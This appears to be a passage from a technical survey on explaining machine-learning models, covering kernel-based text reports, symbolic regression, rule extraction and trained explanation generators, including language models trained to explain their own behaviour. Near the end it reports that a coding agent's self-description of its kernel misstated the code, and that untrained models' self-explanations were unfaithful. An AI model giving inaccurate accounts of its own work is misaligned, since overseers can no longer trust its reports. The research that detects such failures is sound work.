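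For monthly numbers of international airline passengers, the search arrived at LIN + SE × PER × LIN + SE + WN × LIN. The report has one phrase for each of these four components:

| Component | Description | Variation explained so far | Cross-validated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIN | Linearly increasing function | 85.4% | 34.03 |
| SE × PER × LIN | Approximately periodic function with a period of one year and linearly increasing amplitude | 98.5% | 12.44 |
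| SE | Smooth function | 99.8% | 9.10 |
| WN × LIN | Uncorrelated noise with linearly increasing standard deviation | 100% | 9.10 |

The program orders components by how much each one reduces the error, so the order doesn't depend on the units of measurement, as it would if the components were sorted by the size of their regression coefficients. The first two components, a rising trend and a growing yearly cycle, explain 98.5% of the variation.

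The second dataset is annual solar irradiation from 1610 to 2011. The model has eight components, and the first four explain 92.3% of the variation. They are a constant, a second constant that applies only from 1643 until 1716, a smooth function that applies outside those years, and an approximately periodic function, also outside those years, with a period of 10.8 years. Lloyd and colleagues recognize the second component as the Maunder minimum, a time from 1645 to 1715 when sunspots were extremely rare, and the fourth as the roughly 11-year solar cycle. (An equation-search program that they ran on the same data missed both.)

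Those names come from people who know about the sun. The generated summary gives only the dates and the period, and the kernel contains no information about causes.

The summaries also don't state the function itself. A reader of the house-price text could price any home, but couldn't calculate the number of passengers in a given month from the four airline phrases. Longer phrases wouldn't solve this, because the fitted curve of a Gaussian process generally depends on every data point, and there is no short list of coefficients to put into words. The sentences describe what kind of curve each component is, and the report shows the values in plots.

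The reports are more careful about weak components. In the solar model, the error falls by no more than 0.1% after the fifth component, and the summary warns that the later ones may be noise or "artefacts of the model or search procedure". But the text describes only the expression with the best score, so a reader can't tell whether another expression, which would translate into quite different phrases, scored almost as well. Steinruecken, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *The Automatic Statistician*, also point out that the search may miss a better model because it expands only the best candidate in each round.

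There is some evidence that a vocabulary built from trends and cycles suits people. Steinruecken and colleagues describe an experiment by Schulz and others in which participants extended a series of data by hand. Their curves were closer to this program's predictions than to those of other Gaussian process methods. Participants also preferred the program's extensions to those of two alternatives. These tasks involved only curves, however, and did not test whether anyone understood the program's sentences.

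### Why the translation works

The translation depends on two properties of kernels. The first is that if $f_1$ and $f_2$ are independent Gaussian processes with kernels $k_1$ and $k_2$, then $f_1 + f_2$ is a Gaussian process with kernel $k_1 + k_2$. Each product in the expanded expression therefore stands for a separate curve, and the model's function is the sum of these curves, so the program can describe each one on its own.

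The second property is that a kernel changes a product in the same way whatever else the product contains. Multiplying by LIN is equivalent to multiplying the function by a straight line, which changes the size of its swings but not its correlations. Multiplying by σ makes the function go to zero on one side of a date. Multiplying by SE removes correlation between distant dates. One phrase per kernel is therefore enough, and a handful of phrases covers an unlimited number of expressions.

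In the house-price model, an interaction between area and garden made the old sentences about both inputs false. In this grammar, multiplication has its own wording inside a noun phrase, and a new component adds a phrase without changing the form of existing phrases.

*Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery* (Suwandi, Yin and Murphy, 2026) calls such a report "correct by construction" for any kernel the grammar can express. The words are guaranteed to match the kernel, but the kernel may not suit the data. The guarantee is weaker for refinements such as "rapidly varying", because someone had to decide what counts as rapid.

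### When the parts don't separate

Describing the parts of a sum separately makes sense only if each part is uniquely determined, but we observe only the total. If one component goes up by 50 everywhere and another goes down by 50, the predictions stay the same even though the plots of both components change. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) warns that, for this reason, models can predict equally well while giving very different explanations of the data.

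Lloyd and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. The usual periodic kernel is always positive, which amounts to a periodic part plus a constant, and an earlier linear kernel also contained a constant. On the airline data, the model couldn't tell which component the constants belonged to, so its uncertainty about each component was far larger than it needed to be. The constants also spoiled the text, because

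$$(\text{PER} + \text{C}) \times (\text{LIN} + \text{C}) = \text{C} + \text{PER} + \text{LIN} + \text{PER} \times \text{LIN}$$

and a growing cycle would need four phrases instead of one. Subtracting the constants from both kernels solved both problems.

*Additive Gaussian Processes Revisited* (2022) gives a more general remedy for models with several inputs. It makes the split unique by requiring each input's function to average zero over the data distribution, with a similar condition for interactions, and putting the overall level in a separate constant. This helps less when every component depends on the same input, as in the airline model, where the line and the smooth function both depend on time. If the smooth function has a long lengthscale, part of the upward slope could belong to either.

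The additive reading also fails if the model adds its components on a transformed scale. In a model of the logarithm of passenger numbers, "a linearly increasing function" would mean growth by a constant percentage, and the components' effects on passenger numbers would multiply instead of adding. Each phrase would still be true of the logarithm, but most readers would think it described the number of passengers.

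Even when the parts separate, there may be too many of them. The expression $(k_1+k_2)(k_3+k_4)(k_5+k_6)$ contains six kernels but expands into eight products. The search score counts parameters in the compact form, so it can favour expressions that produce long reports. Lloyd and colleagues therefore tried a variant that multiplies out the brackets during the search, so that the score penalizes every repeated kernel.

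The variant produced shorter reports but was somewhat less accurate. Lloyd and colleagues tested both versions on 13 series and divided each error by that of the best method on the same series. For predicting the last tenth of a series, the median ratio was 1.45 for the variant and 1.07 for the unrestricted search, although the variant did better on five series. For filling in missing points, the medians were 1.06 and 1.00, so the variant lost accuracy mostly in extrapolation.

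### Kernels that are hard to describe

The modifiers keep a constant meaning partly because the program simplifies expressions before translating them. SE normally becomes "whose shape changes smoothly", but "uncorrelated noise whose shape changes smoothly" would be nonsense. The program never writes this because the simplification rules have already removed the SE. The phrase for PER, "modulated by a periodic function", is slightly imprecise because it suggests multiplying two functions together. Such a product has the right covariance, but the product of two functions drawn from Gaussian processes is not generally Gaussian.

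Lloyd and colleagues removed some kernels from the language because they found no good way to describe them in words. One was the rational quadratic kernel, which is equivalent to a mixture of infinitely many SE kernels with different lengthscales. When an earlier system used it on the Mauna Loa record of carbon dioxide, a single component captured both a medium-term trend and short-term variation, and no simple phrase describes such a curve. Without this kernel, the new program found a separate component for each timescale and could describe each one. Lloyd and colleagues also left out the Matérn kernel, another common choice for smooth or slightly rough curves, for similar reasons.

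These removals seem to have done little harm, since the remaining kernels can express nearly the same models and the earlier system's accuracy was almost identical. But the program can describe every model it finds partly because its designers excluded the models it couldn't describe. Steinruecken and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction may reduce accuracy.

Tong, Tran and colleagues later faced the same choice in *Learning Compositional Sparse Gaussian Processes with a Shrinkage Prior* (2021). They kept their kernels as weighted sums so that each part could be described in words, and used a method that pushes most of the weights towards zero. They contrast this with kernels composed by a network of alternating sums and products, which predict well but are hard to interpret. A program could in principle multiply out such a network too, but it would soon produce an unmanageable number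 of phrases.

### Kernels found without a grammar

Language models can now write kernels as computer programs, with no fixed set of building blocks. In *Automated Kernel Discovery Towards Understanding High-dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2026), one language model proposes a formula and another turns it into code. Suwandi and colleagues use coding agents for the whole process.

A grammar guarantees that every expression is a valid kernel and has a description. Free-form programs have neither guarantee. When Suwandi and colleagues took unrestricted programs that had passed numerical checks on random inputs and tried other scales or numbers of inputs, between 22% and 58% failed. To restore validity, they let an agent write only a component, such as a transformation of the inputs, which trusted code then assembles into a kernel using a rule that always produces a valid one. The programs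 still lack guaranteed descriptions, because the component can be almost any calculation and nobody can write a phrase for it in advance.

The extra freedom improved accuracy. On standard test functions for optimization, the open search beat a search limited to combinations of known kernels in 11 of 12 comparisons, and its error was about 8% lower. The known kernels included the Matérn and the rational quadratic, so a search using Lloyd and colleagues' smaller vocabulary might have done even worse.

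To write descriptions, Suwandi and colleagues start from the agent's own account. Before submitting code, each agent registers its kernel's mathematical form, the closest known kernel and the behaviour it expects. The program's parameters have not yet been tuned, so the account describes what the agent intended. Suwandi and colleagues condense it into a short report and check every claim against the final program.

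The checks found mistakes. One agent wrote a forecasting kernel for monthly greenhouse gas records and described part of it as an annual cycle. The program scales time from 0 to 1 over the whole record, so in a 33-year record, a year is about 0.03 and an annual cycle has a frequency of 33. The agent used 0.03 as the frequency, which gives a wave with a period about 33 times the length of the record, or more than 1,000 years. The kernel's 36 waves all had periods between 7 and 47 times the length of the record, so together they acted as a slow trend.

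This mistake wasn't apparent from the kernel's forecasts, which ranked first among 58 candidates on two records that the search had never used, both of gases that rise and then decline. A slow bend evidently helped there, even if the agent hadn't intended one. The Automatic Statistician couldn't make this mistake, because it takes the period it reports from the tuned kernel.

In another case, the agent expected patterns that repeat at several scales, but the tuned kernel had only one fold, which makes values at mirrored points more likely to agree. Both accounts came from GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen-3.8 Max, which took turns as the agent. The reports on two kernels by GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model, list no comparable mistakes, but two kernels are too few to show that its accounts are reliable.

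Reading the code isn't enough either. A kernel for predicting the speed of enzyme reactions contains features for temperature and acidity, so someone who read only the code would probably report that both matter. But tuning had set their weights so low that changing either input had no visible effect at any of the 100 points that Suwandi and colleagues tested. They note that the inputs could still matter elsewhere.

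The checked reports are also harder to read than the older ones. One describes "an explicit 248-feature map" built from ten response shapes at three scales, which is much more technical than "a smooth function". Suwandi and colleagues present such reports for five selected kernels. Each kernel stays fixed and serves many datasets, so one check can be reused across them, but every new kernel needs its own check. Lloyd and colleagues did most of their checking once, when they chose the kernels and wrote the table.

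## Formulas and rules as explanations

A kernel expression is short enough to translate phrase by phrase, but a neural network written out as a formula is too long, since even a few hundred weights would fill a page with numbers that mean little on their own. Researchers who want a readable formula either design the network to have one or fit a shorter formula to its behavior.

### The model itself or an imitation

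The salary formula *is* the salary model, so it can't misdescribe the model. Some neural networks are also formulas. In *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026), a trained logical network is a logical formula if all its units meet a certain condition, and anyone can read that formula off exactly. *MorphingNet* (Gao, Yi and Sun, 2026) uses units that change smoothly between exponentials, sine waves, powers and logarithms during training. The network is a formula throughout, and a final step rewrites it into shorter expressions.

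For an ordinary network, the formula is a surrogate, so it matters what the formula is fitted to. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) fitted formulas to a small network's predictions for 196 items, not to the actual outcomes. A formula fitted to the outcomes might have predicted them better, but it would have been a separate model of the outcomes rather than an explanation of the network.

A Kolmogorov-Arnold network can be an intermediate case. It learns a separate curve for each connection, and perhaps only some of these curves lie close to a simple formula. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) measures the share of active connections whose curves are close to one.

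### How symbolic regression works

Symbolic regression searches for both the form of a formula and its numbers, while ordinary regression fixes the form and tunes only the numbers. It represents each candidate formula as an expression tree, whose nodes are operators, constants and inputs. The expression $x \times (x+1)$ has five nodes: two operators, two copies of $x$ and the constant 1. The number of nodes is the usual measure of a formula's size.

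Suppose a network predicts a builder's quote for a patio, in hundreds of pounds, from the patio's width $x$ in metres. For widths of 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres, it predicts 2.1, 5.9, 11.9 and 20.1. We search for a formula that approximates these predictions using addition, multiplication and constants.

PySR, a widely used program, starts with many small random expressions, by default 40 populations of 1,000 (*Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, 2023). It then draws a few expressions from a population, usually two, and compares their fitness, which combines error and size (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, *SymTorch*, 2026). Suppose it draws $x + 7.5$ and $x \times x$. Both have three nodes, but their mean squared errors are 32.5 and 7.5, so $x \times x$ probably wins.

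The program then copies the winner and mutates the copy. If one $x$ becomes $(x + 0.5)$, the error falls to 1.9. Other mutations change an operator or remove a node, and a crossover swaps branches between two trees. The program also sometimes simplifies expressions and tunes their constants. Here, tuning changes 0.5 to 1, and the error falls to 0.01.

Throughout the search, the program keeps the most accurate expression of each size:

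| Size | Best expression | Mean squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 46.2 | |
| 3 | 4.33 × x | 5.4 | 1.1 |
| 5 | x × (x + 1) | 0.01 | 3.1 |
| 7 | x × (1.02 × x + 0.94) | 0.008 | 0.1 |

The score measures how much accuracy each extra node buys:

$$\text{score}_j = -\frac{\log(\text{error}_j/\text{error}_{j-1})}{\text{size}_j - \text{size}_{j-1}}$$

PySR picks the expression with the highest score, $x \times (x+1)$. The longer formula is slightly more accurate, but not by enough to justify two more nodes.

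Four points are too few to determine the formula's form, though. The formula $1.2x^2 + 1$ is also off by exactly 0.1 on every prediction, but it gives £12,100 for a 10-metre patio, while $x(x+1)$ gives £11,000. When the target is a network, we can easily check by running the network at 10 metres and comparing its output with these values.

Longer formulas are much harder to find. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) explains that the number of possible expressions grows at least exponentially with the number of operators, and that every known method recovers fewer formulas as their size increases. Even so, *InsightSR* (2026), which uses language models to guide the search, exactly recovered 95% of 100 well-known formulas from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. *A-SR* (2026) warns that language models have probably seen such formulas in their training text, so some of these recoveries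 may be recall. This would be a particular problem when explaining a network, because a recalled textbook law describes what the network ought to compute, which may differ from what it does compute.

### Extracting rules from a network

Rule extraction turns a trained classifier into if-then statements. Some methods use only the network's inputs and outputs, while others work through its layers. *xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) works through the layers and shows every step on a tiny network. The network has two inputs, hidden layers of four and two units, and one output, with 25 parameters in total. Its task is exclusive or (XOR), so it should output 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

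The program runs the training examples through the network and records the output of every unit. It then works backwards from the answer, using a standard decision-tree algorithm to find thresholds:

1. The class is 0 if a certain unit in the second hidden layer is at most −0.372, and 1 otherwise.
2. That unit is at most −0.372 if a certain unit in the first hidden layer is either at most 0.223 or above 0.746.
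3. The first-layer unit is at most 0.223 if both inputs are 0, and above 0.746 if both are 1.

Each step adds two rules, for a total of six, and these involve only two of the six hidden units. Chained together, the rules imply that the network outputs 0 when its inputs match and 1 when they differ.

Trieu and Son then tried larger networks on 1,000 examples with ten inputs, of which only two affected the correct answer. The best network was 96.3% accurate and its rules were 94% accurate. When three inputs mattered, the figures were 92.3% and 82.4%. Trieu and Son call the ratio of the two accuracies "fidelity", which would be about 98% in the two-input case, but this ratio doesn't measure how often the rules agree with the network. In that case, the network was wrong on 3.7% of examples and the rules on 6%, so they could disagree on between 2.3% and 9.7% of examples, depending on how far their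 mistakes overlap. The algorithm also derives its top-level rules from the correct labels, not from the network's outputs, so the rules tend towards the correct answer where the network is wrong.

The paper gives no rule counts for these larger networks, but it says the extracted program grows in proportion to the network and may be hard to inspect. The task can still be described in one sentence, so the method must account for much of the program's length.

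*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) compares how many rules two methods needed to explain the same kind of graph network, which classifies items using the links between them. On the Cora dataset, the newer method matched 90.7% of the network's decisions with 77 rules, while the older one matched 78.6% with 318. On PubMed, the newer method matched 99.9% with 31 rules and the older one 69.7% with 153. The number of rules therefore depends heavily on which conditions a method can use in them, so a shorter list may exist even when a method produces a long one.

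A list of rules can also be correct without fully specifying the function. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) calls a set of rules exhaustive if it allows at most one output for every input. "Reject anyone with three missed payments" may be true of a credit model, but it isn't exhaustive because it doesn't determine the output for other applicants.

### Replacing parts of a network

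Researchers can put a symbolic surrogate into the network in place of the original part and see how the network's behavior changes, which they can't do with a prose description. Tan and colleagues did this with a language model of 1.5 billion parameters, replacing the blocks that process each word's internal representation between attention steps. Symbolic regression can't handle thousands of inputs, so they first used principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated numbers with a few weighted sums, to compress each block's inputs to 32 numbers and its outputs to eight. They then fitted one formula to each of the eight outputs.

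Replacing one of the model's 28 blocks with formulas raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 0.44. Replacing four raised it by up to three points, about a 10% increase in the underlying prediction error. The formulas did better than removing the blocks. They also did at least as well as keeping the original blocks but compressing their inputs and outputs, so most of the damage came from the compression, not the formulas.

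In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) replaced attention heads with short Python programs. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that determine how much each word draws on other words. A language model wrote each program to reproduce a head's behaviour, working from examples. Replacing a quarter of the heads in three language models raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average.

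Many of the replaced heads may have been doing very little, so this result may not mean that a quarter of the heads have been explained. Hayes and colleagues also switched the same heads off. In TinyLlama, this was no worse than using the programs until about a quarter of the heads were off. In the other two models, the programs were better at every proportion tested. Many of the best-fitting programs are simple, and a common one in GPT-2 mostly directs attention to the first word. A substantial share of heads still have no program that matches them well.

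Formulas are cleaner when the network's design gives each part a separate function. Tan and colleagues trained networks on moving particles, with one component for the force between each pair. The formulas for that component matched the true force law in all four systems tested. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) built a small transformer whose attention only copies values and whose arithmetic units usually read only two values. The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, such as adding two numbers or finding the larger one. On one of the other four, a physics simulation, accuracy was 2%.

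Without such a design, the formula may be complicated even if the task is simple. Tan and colleagues used PySR to fit a formula to a small language model's three-digit additions. PySR selected one with a sine and two reciprocals, although the plain sum $x_0 + x_1$ was among the shorter candidates. They interpret the extra terms as systematic errors by the model, but the terms could also be by-products of the search. One way to check is to repeat the search, as *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* did 50 times, and keep only the components that recur. *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) similarly argues that an extracted formula should survive reasonable changes in training as well as being numerically accurate.

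### What makes a symbol explanatory

Replacing part of a model with symbols shows that the symbols work in its place, but not that anyone understands them. A symbol explains something only if the reader can identify what it refers to and knows how it combines with other symbols, and if the resulting statement is true of the model. In the house-price formula, "1.2 × area" meets all three conditions, while other formulas and rules meet only some of them.

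Consider an exact formula over engineered variables. Let $u$ stand for 0.6 × area − 0.4 × age. The house-price formula then becomes

$$\text{predicted price} = 50 + 2u + 30 \times \text{garden}$$

This formula is shorter than the original, just as accurate, and uses familiar arithmetic. But nobody can observe a home's $u$ directly, so a reader has to substitute its definition, which brings back the longer formula. Substitution doesn't help with the formulas for language-model blocks, because each variable is a weighted sum of internal numbers that have no everyday meaning either. Those formulas are useful for faster computation, and perhaps to an engineer, but a reader can't learn from them what the block does.

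A variable with a familiar name can mislead readers more than one called $u$. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extracts rules from language models trained to classify text, using variables named after words. A variable is "on" when the network's internal activity points towards its word. For a film comment that included "soooo bad", the variable *amazing* was on, triggered by "soooo". Across six yes-or-no tasks, the text contained the variable's word for only about 10% of activations. Gao and colleagues state that the names label internal events, not ordinary meanings. Even so, a reader who sees "NOT bad" in a rule will probably think they understand it, whereas $u$ would prompt them to look up the definition.

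Algebraically equal formulas can suggest different explanations. The patio formula can be written as $x(x+1)$ or $x^2 + x$. The first suggests a rectangle one metre longer than it is wide, at £100 per square metre. The second suggests a square patio at £100 per square metre, plus edging along one side at £100 per metre. Both expressions have five nodes and give the same quote for every width, so neither can be preferred for its error or size. Both describe the function correctly, but only the builder could say which patio is being priced.

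The same ambiguity affects stories about what happens inside a network. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, which simulates a spring, the network normally learns

$$y_t = y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t$$

where $y_t$ is the output at step $t$ and $x_t$ the input. When they blocked access to the two previous outputs, it learned $y_t = -y_{t-3} + x_t + x_{t-1}$ instead. Substituting the first formula into itself gives the second, so the outputs are the same. One network looks back two steps and the other three. Similarly, a network can find the larger of two numbers by arithmetic or by copying it. A formula that is true of the function may therefore be false as an account of the steps, and only an examination of the network can tell the difference.

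(Even recognizing that two formulas are equal can be hard, since no procedure can decide it in every case. Kahlmeyer and colleagues found that comparing values at 1,000 random points gave the same results as algebra in their tests.)

A short rule that holds for 95% of inputs isn't necessarily informative. If a fraud detector clears 95% of payments, the rule "it clears every payment" agrees with it 95% of the time but explains nothing. The J-Miner rules are more informative. On a task of distinguishing formal from informal text, always guessing the more common answer would match 51.5% of the decisions of a classifier with 800 million parameters. A rule with at most five conditions matched 94%, and a weighted sum of 16 variables matched 95.3%. On sarcasm, which was harder, the rule matched 69% and the weighted sum 75%.

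But the disagreements are more common when the classifier is wrong. Gao and colleagues looked at 281 texts from the six tasks that the classifiers had misclassified, and the weighted sums matched the classifier's answer on only 66% of them, where chance would give 50%. People often want an explanation because a decision looks wrong, and those are the cases where these rules are least reliable. It is true that the classifier usually follows the rule, but false that it always does, and a description of the exceptions would make the explanation more useful.

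A symbolic explanation can also be untrue of the model because its symbols were not derived from the model. Bennetot, Laurent and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Explainable Neural-Symbolic Visual Reasoning*, discuss systems that explain a network's output using facts and rules supplied by a person. The words refer to familiar things and the logic is sound, but nothing connects the rules to the network's calculation. Such an explanation describes what the network should have learned rather than what it learned. Bennetot and colleagues propose extracting the rules from the network instead.

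### Symbols or prose

The strongest reason to prefer symbols is that they leave less unspecified. "This head attends to the previous word" doesn't specify what the head does with the first word of a text, but a program has to. Hayes and colleagues inserted their programs into a network and measured the effect, which they point out can't be done with an English description. Symbols also support calculation. A customer with £2,000 can solve $x(x+1) = 20$ and find that, according to the model, they can afford a patio four metres wide. The description "wider patios cost more, increasingly so" is true but too vague to give them that width.

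These benefits depend on whether the reader can use the symbols. Bennetot and colleagues argue that symbolic explanations suit non-technical users because such explanations can express causes and contrasts, but they did not test this with readers. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviewed 273 studies that combine symbols with deep learning and found few experiments with people.

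Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, did test people on formulas. Their 334 respondents estimated outputs, matched formulas to graphs and answered questions such as whether a formula was always defined. Virgolin and colleagues combined correctness and confidence into a score out of 100 and fitted a regression to it:

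$$\text{score} = 79.1 - 0.2\,\ell - 0.5\,n_o - 3.4\,n_f - 4.5\,n_c$$

Here $\ell$ is the size, $n_o$ the number of operations, $n_f$ the number of operations beyond basic arithmetic, such as sines and roots, and $n_c$ the number of times one of these is directly inside another. Adding a constant lowers the score by 0.9 points because it adds one operation and two nodes. Adding a sine directly inside an existing square root lowers it by 8.6. The regression explains only about half of the variation in scores, but it suggests that size alone is a poor measure of readability. When Virgolin and colleagues used this score instead of size in symbolic regression, the formulas were at least as accurate for the same trade-off between accuracy and readability.

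Most invitations went to students and staff in research groups, and others to a mathematics forum, so people who rarely use algebra would probably score lower. Some formulas are easy to put into words for them. The patio formula can be written as "multiply the width by one more than the width" without losing anything. But translating the language model's addition formula word for word, with its sine and two reciprocals, would make it longer and no easier to follow.

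## Explanations from trained text generators

Templates and kernel tables contain only phrases that someone chose. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' 2019 definition also covers systems that learn to write explanations. Training on thousands of example texts adjusts such a system's parameters until it produces similar ones. What a reader can learn about a model from these explanations depends on which texts the generator learned to imitate and what information about the model it receives.

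### A second network that justifies a classifier

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) built a text generator to explain the choices of a classifier that sorts bird photos into 200 species with 84% accuracy, which they describe in *Generating Visual Explanations*. The generator receives the species the classifier chose and 8,192 numbers the classifier computes just before its final step. For a western grebe, it might write that the bird has a long white neck, a pointed yellow beak and a red eye.

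The generator is trained to reproduce sentences that people wrote about the photos, five for each photo. These people were describing the birds and had not been asked to explain a classification. Training also rewards the generator when a second network, which receives only the sentence, gives the correct species a high probability. This favours distinctive details such as the red eye over "a white bird with grey wings", which fits many species. The second network identified the correct species from 22% of the sentences that people wrote and 59% of the generated ones. Two experienced bird watchers also ranked sentences from five versions of the system for 91 photos. The full version ranked best, but only narrowly, with an average rank of 2.78 where chance would give 3.

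Hendricks and colleagues call these sentences justifications, because they describe how the visible evidence fits the label. They contrast justifications with "introspection" explanations, which would describe how the classifier reached its output, for example "because filter 2 has a high activation". A justification can also match the label but not the photo. When they gave the generator a photo of a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting", it mentioned colours that the bird didn't have.

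A follow-up, *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018), splits each sentence into phrases about the bird's attributes and uses a trained model to check whether each phrase matches the photo. This catches false claims about the bird, but not true claims about attributes that didn't affect the classifier's decision.

### An answer and a reason from one network

Another approach trains a single network to give both the answer and the reason. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, started from about 570,000 pairs of sentences, where the task is to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. They showed crowd workers each pair with its correct answer and asked why that answer was correct. In one pair, the first sentence describes an adult holding a stick and the second describes an adult walking away empty-handed. The worker wrote that holding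 a stick implies using one's hands.

The network converts each pair into a list of numbers. One part of the network uses the list to choose an answer, and another uses the list and that answer to write a reason. Training teaches the network to produce both the correct answer and the worker's reason. Adding the reasons lowered accuracy only slightly, from 84.01% to 83.96%.

The network's reasons also did well on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference texts. They scored 22.4, while the workers' reasons scored 22.5 when compared with each other. But when Camburu and colleagues read the output for 100 pairs, they found that only 35% of the network's 80 correct answers came with a correct reason. A correct reason here is one that supports the answer, so it may still not describe how the network chose that answer.

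They also built a version that writes the reason first, after which a separate network chooses the answer from that reason alone. Accuracy fell to about 82%, but in the best version 64% of the reasons were correct. The text does determine the answer in this design, though perhaps more through its phrasing than its argument. A network given only the workers' reasons recovered the answer 97% of the time, and wording such as "does not imply" probably helped. The design does not explain how the first network arrived at its text.

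### Prose from a table of scores

A generator can also work from an explanation that already exists as numbers. In *Natural Language Explanations for Machine Learning Classification Decisions*, Burton, Al Moubayed and Enshaei (2023) used SHAP and three similar methods to score how much each input contributed to predictions by ten types of model on 40 datasets. Eight computer scientists wrote descriptions of charts of these scores. About a third of their 700 descriptions failed a manual check for accuracy, leaving 469.

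Burton and colleagues fine-tuned two pre-trained language models, BART and T5, on the accepted texts, which averaged 188 words. The generator receives the predicted probabilities and the scores as a line of text, with codes such as F4 in place of the inputs' names so that it can't rely on information about wine or employment from its pre-training. It doesn't receive the inputs' values or anything from inside the classifier.

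They checked eight versions of BART on 30 predictions each. Between 25% and 42% of the sentences contained an error or made no sense, and even the best version averaged one and a half bad sentences per text. That version did well on the predicted class (9% wrong) and the most important inputs (14%), but 53% of its sentences about unnamed groups were wrong. For example, a sentence might say that "all the remaining features" lower the probability, which is false if there is a single exception. T5 did better when it only had to answer specific questions about the scores. It got 91% right, but only 73% when asked for the least important inputs.

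General-purpose language models have since largely replaced fine-tuned BART and T5 for this task. They need a prompt instead of hundreds of expert texts, and the better ones made few errors in the tests by Van den Bulck and colleagues.

| System | What it learned to write | What the human writers had in front of them | What the generator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendricks and colleagues | Descriptions of birds that also identify the species | The photo | The classifier's choice and its last internal numbers |
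| Camburu and colleagues | Reasons for the correct answer | The sentence pair and the correct answer | The network's own encoding of the pair and its answer |
| Burton and colleagues | Descriptions of a chart | The chart of scores | The same scores as text |

### The training-target objection

The central objection to learned explanations concerns what the human writers had in front of them:

1. Training rewards the generator for writing what people would write.
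2. People wrote their texts without seeing the model's computation.
3. If two models give the same answers but compute them differently, the target texts are therefore the same for both.
4. A generator can match those texts equally well whichever computation took place, so a good score is no evidence that its text describes the model's computation.

The sentence pairs in e-SNLI show how this could happen. Words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in second sentences that contradict the first, so a network that receives only the second sentence can choose the right answer 67% of the time. Suppose a network answers "contradiction" because it has detected the word "sleeping". No worker would give that as a reason, so training teaches the network to write a good reason, such as "a person can't sleep and run at the same time", even though it never compared the two sentences.

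Camburu and colleagues found that a network given only the second sentence got 66 of 100 answers right but gave only about seven correct reasons. A correct reason is therefore some evidence that the generator used both sentences, but it isn't evidence that the part of the network that chose the answer used them as the reason describes.

The objection is weaker against Burton and colleagues' work. Their writers saw the same scores that the generator receives, so anyone can check the text against those scores. Whether the scores describe the classifier is a separate question about SHAP and the other methods.

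In their survey *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021) argue that if people's explanations for a task differ greatly, a model trained on them can't be expected to be more consistent. Training on people's texts also rewards the qualities that make readers trust an explanation. Luo, Ivison and colleagues warn that an explanation that is trusted but not faithful may be the worst case, because it can hide a biased decision.

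### Access to the model's internals

A generator needs access to the model's internal numbers to describe the model accurately rather than guess, but access alone doesn't answer the objection. The bird generator and the e-SNLI network both had access, but their training never rewarded them for reporting how the model used those numbers.

### Training on verified descriptions

A better reply is to replace the human texts with descriptions that experiments on the model have confirmed. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did this with Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. In one task, they gave it a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: B", then removed the hint and recorded whether and how the answer changed. In another, they had the model complete a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced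 some of its internal numbers with those from the same sentence about Rome. They then trained a copy of the model to state the results of such experiments and tested it on new cases. For comparison, they trained a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same results.

| Model that explains Qwen3-8B | Exactly right about swapped internal numbers | Exactly right about removed hints |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
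| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The second premise of the objection is false here, because the targets come from the model's own behaviour in experiments. The untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6% of the hint cases, although the answer changed in about half of them. This shows that a language model's explanations may be unreliable without training for this task.

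Li and colleagues interpret Qwen's lead over Llama as privileged access, meaning that a model can use its own internals to explain itself better than another model could. For the hints, the lead could have a simpler cause. A copy of Qwen can work out what Qwen would answer without the hint, while Llama would tend to arrive at its own answer. The copy's explanation would still be true, but producing it requires no knowledge of how Qwen works.

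A further task suggests that an explainer model's similarity to the model it explains matters more than whether they are the same model. Li and colleagues trained models to describe which texts activate a given pattern inside Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with reference descriptions, and its predecessor Llama-3-8B scored 77. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 64, rising to 74 when the researchers first trained a conversion between its internal numbers and those of Llama-3.1-8B.

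### Scoring by the model's behaviour

Li and colleagues kept the original Qwen fixed and trained a copy to explain it. If a model is trained to explain itself, its behaviour may change during training, which would make the verified descriptions out of date. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) studied this case by training Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer would change if part of the prompt were removed, using labels from its behaviour before training. The training also penalized changes in the model's ordinary answers, but some changed anyway.

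The explanations then matched the new behaviour better than the old behaviour in the labels. Where the two differed, the explanations agreed with the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints in exam questions, 82% for moral judgements that might depend on whether a story is in the first or third person, and 63% for refusals that might depend on the user's stated role. A model that had only learned to imitate its labels would have favoured the old behaviour, as the model did when Guo and colleagues removed the penalty.

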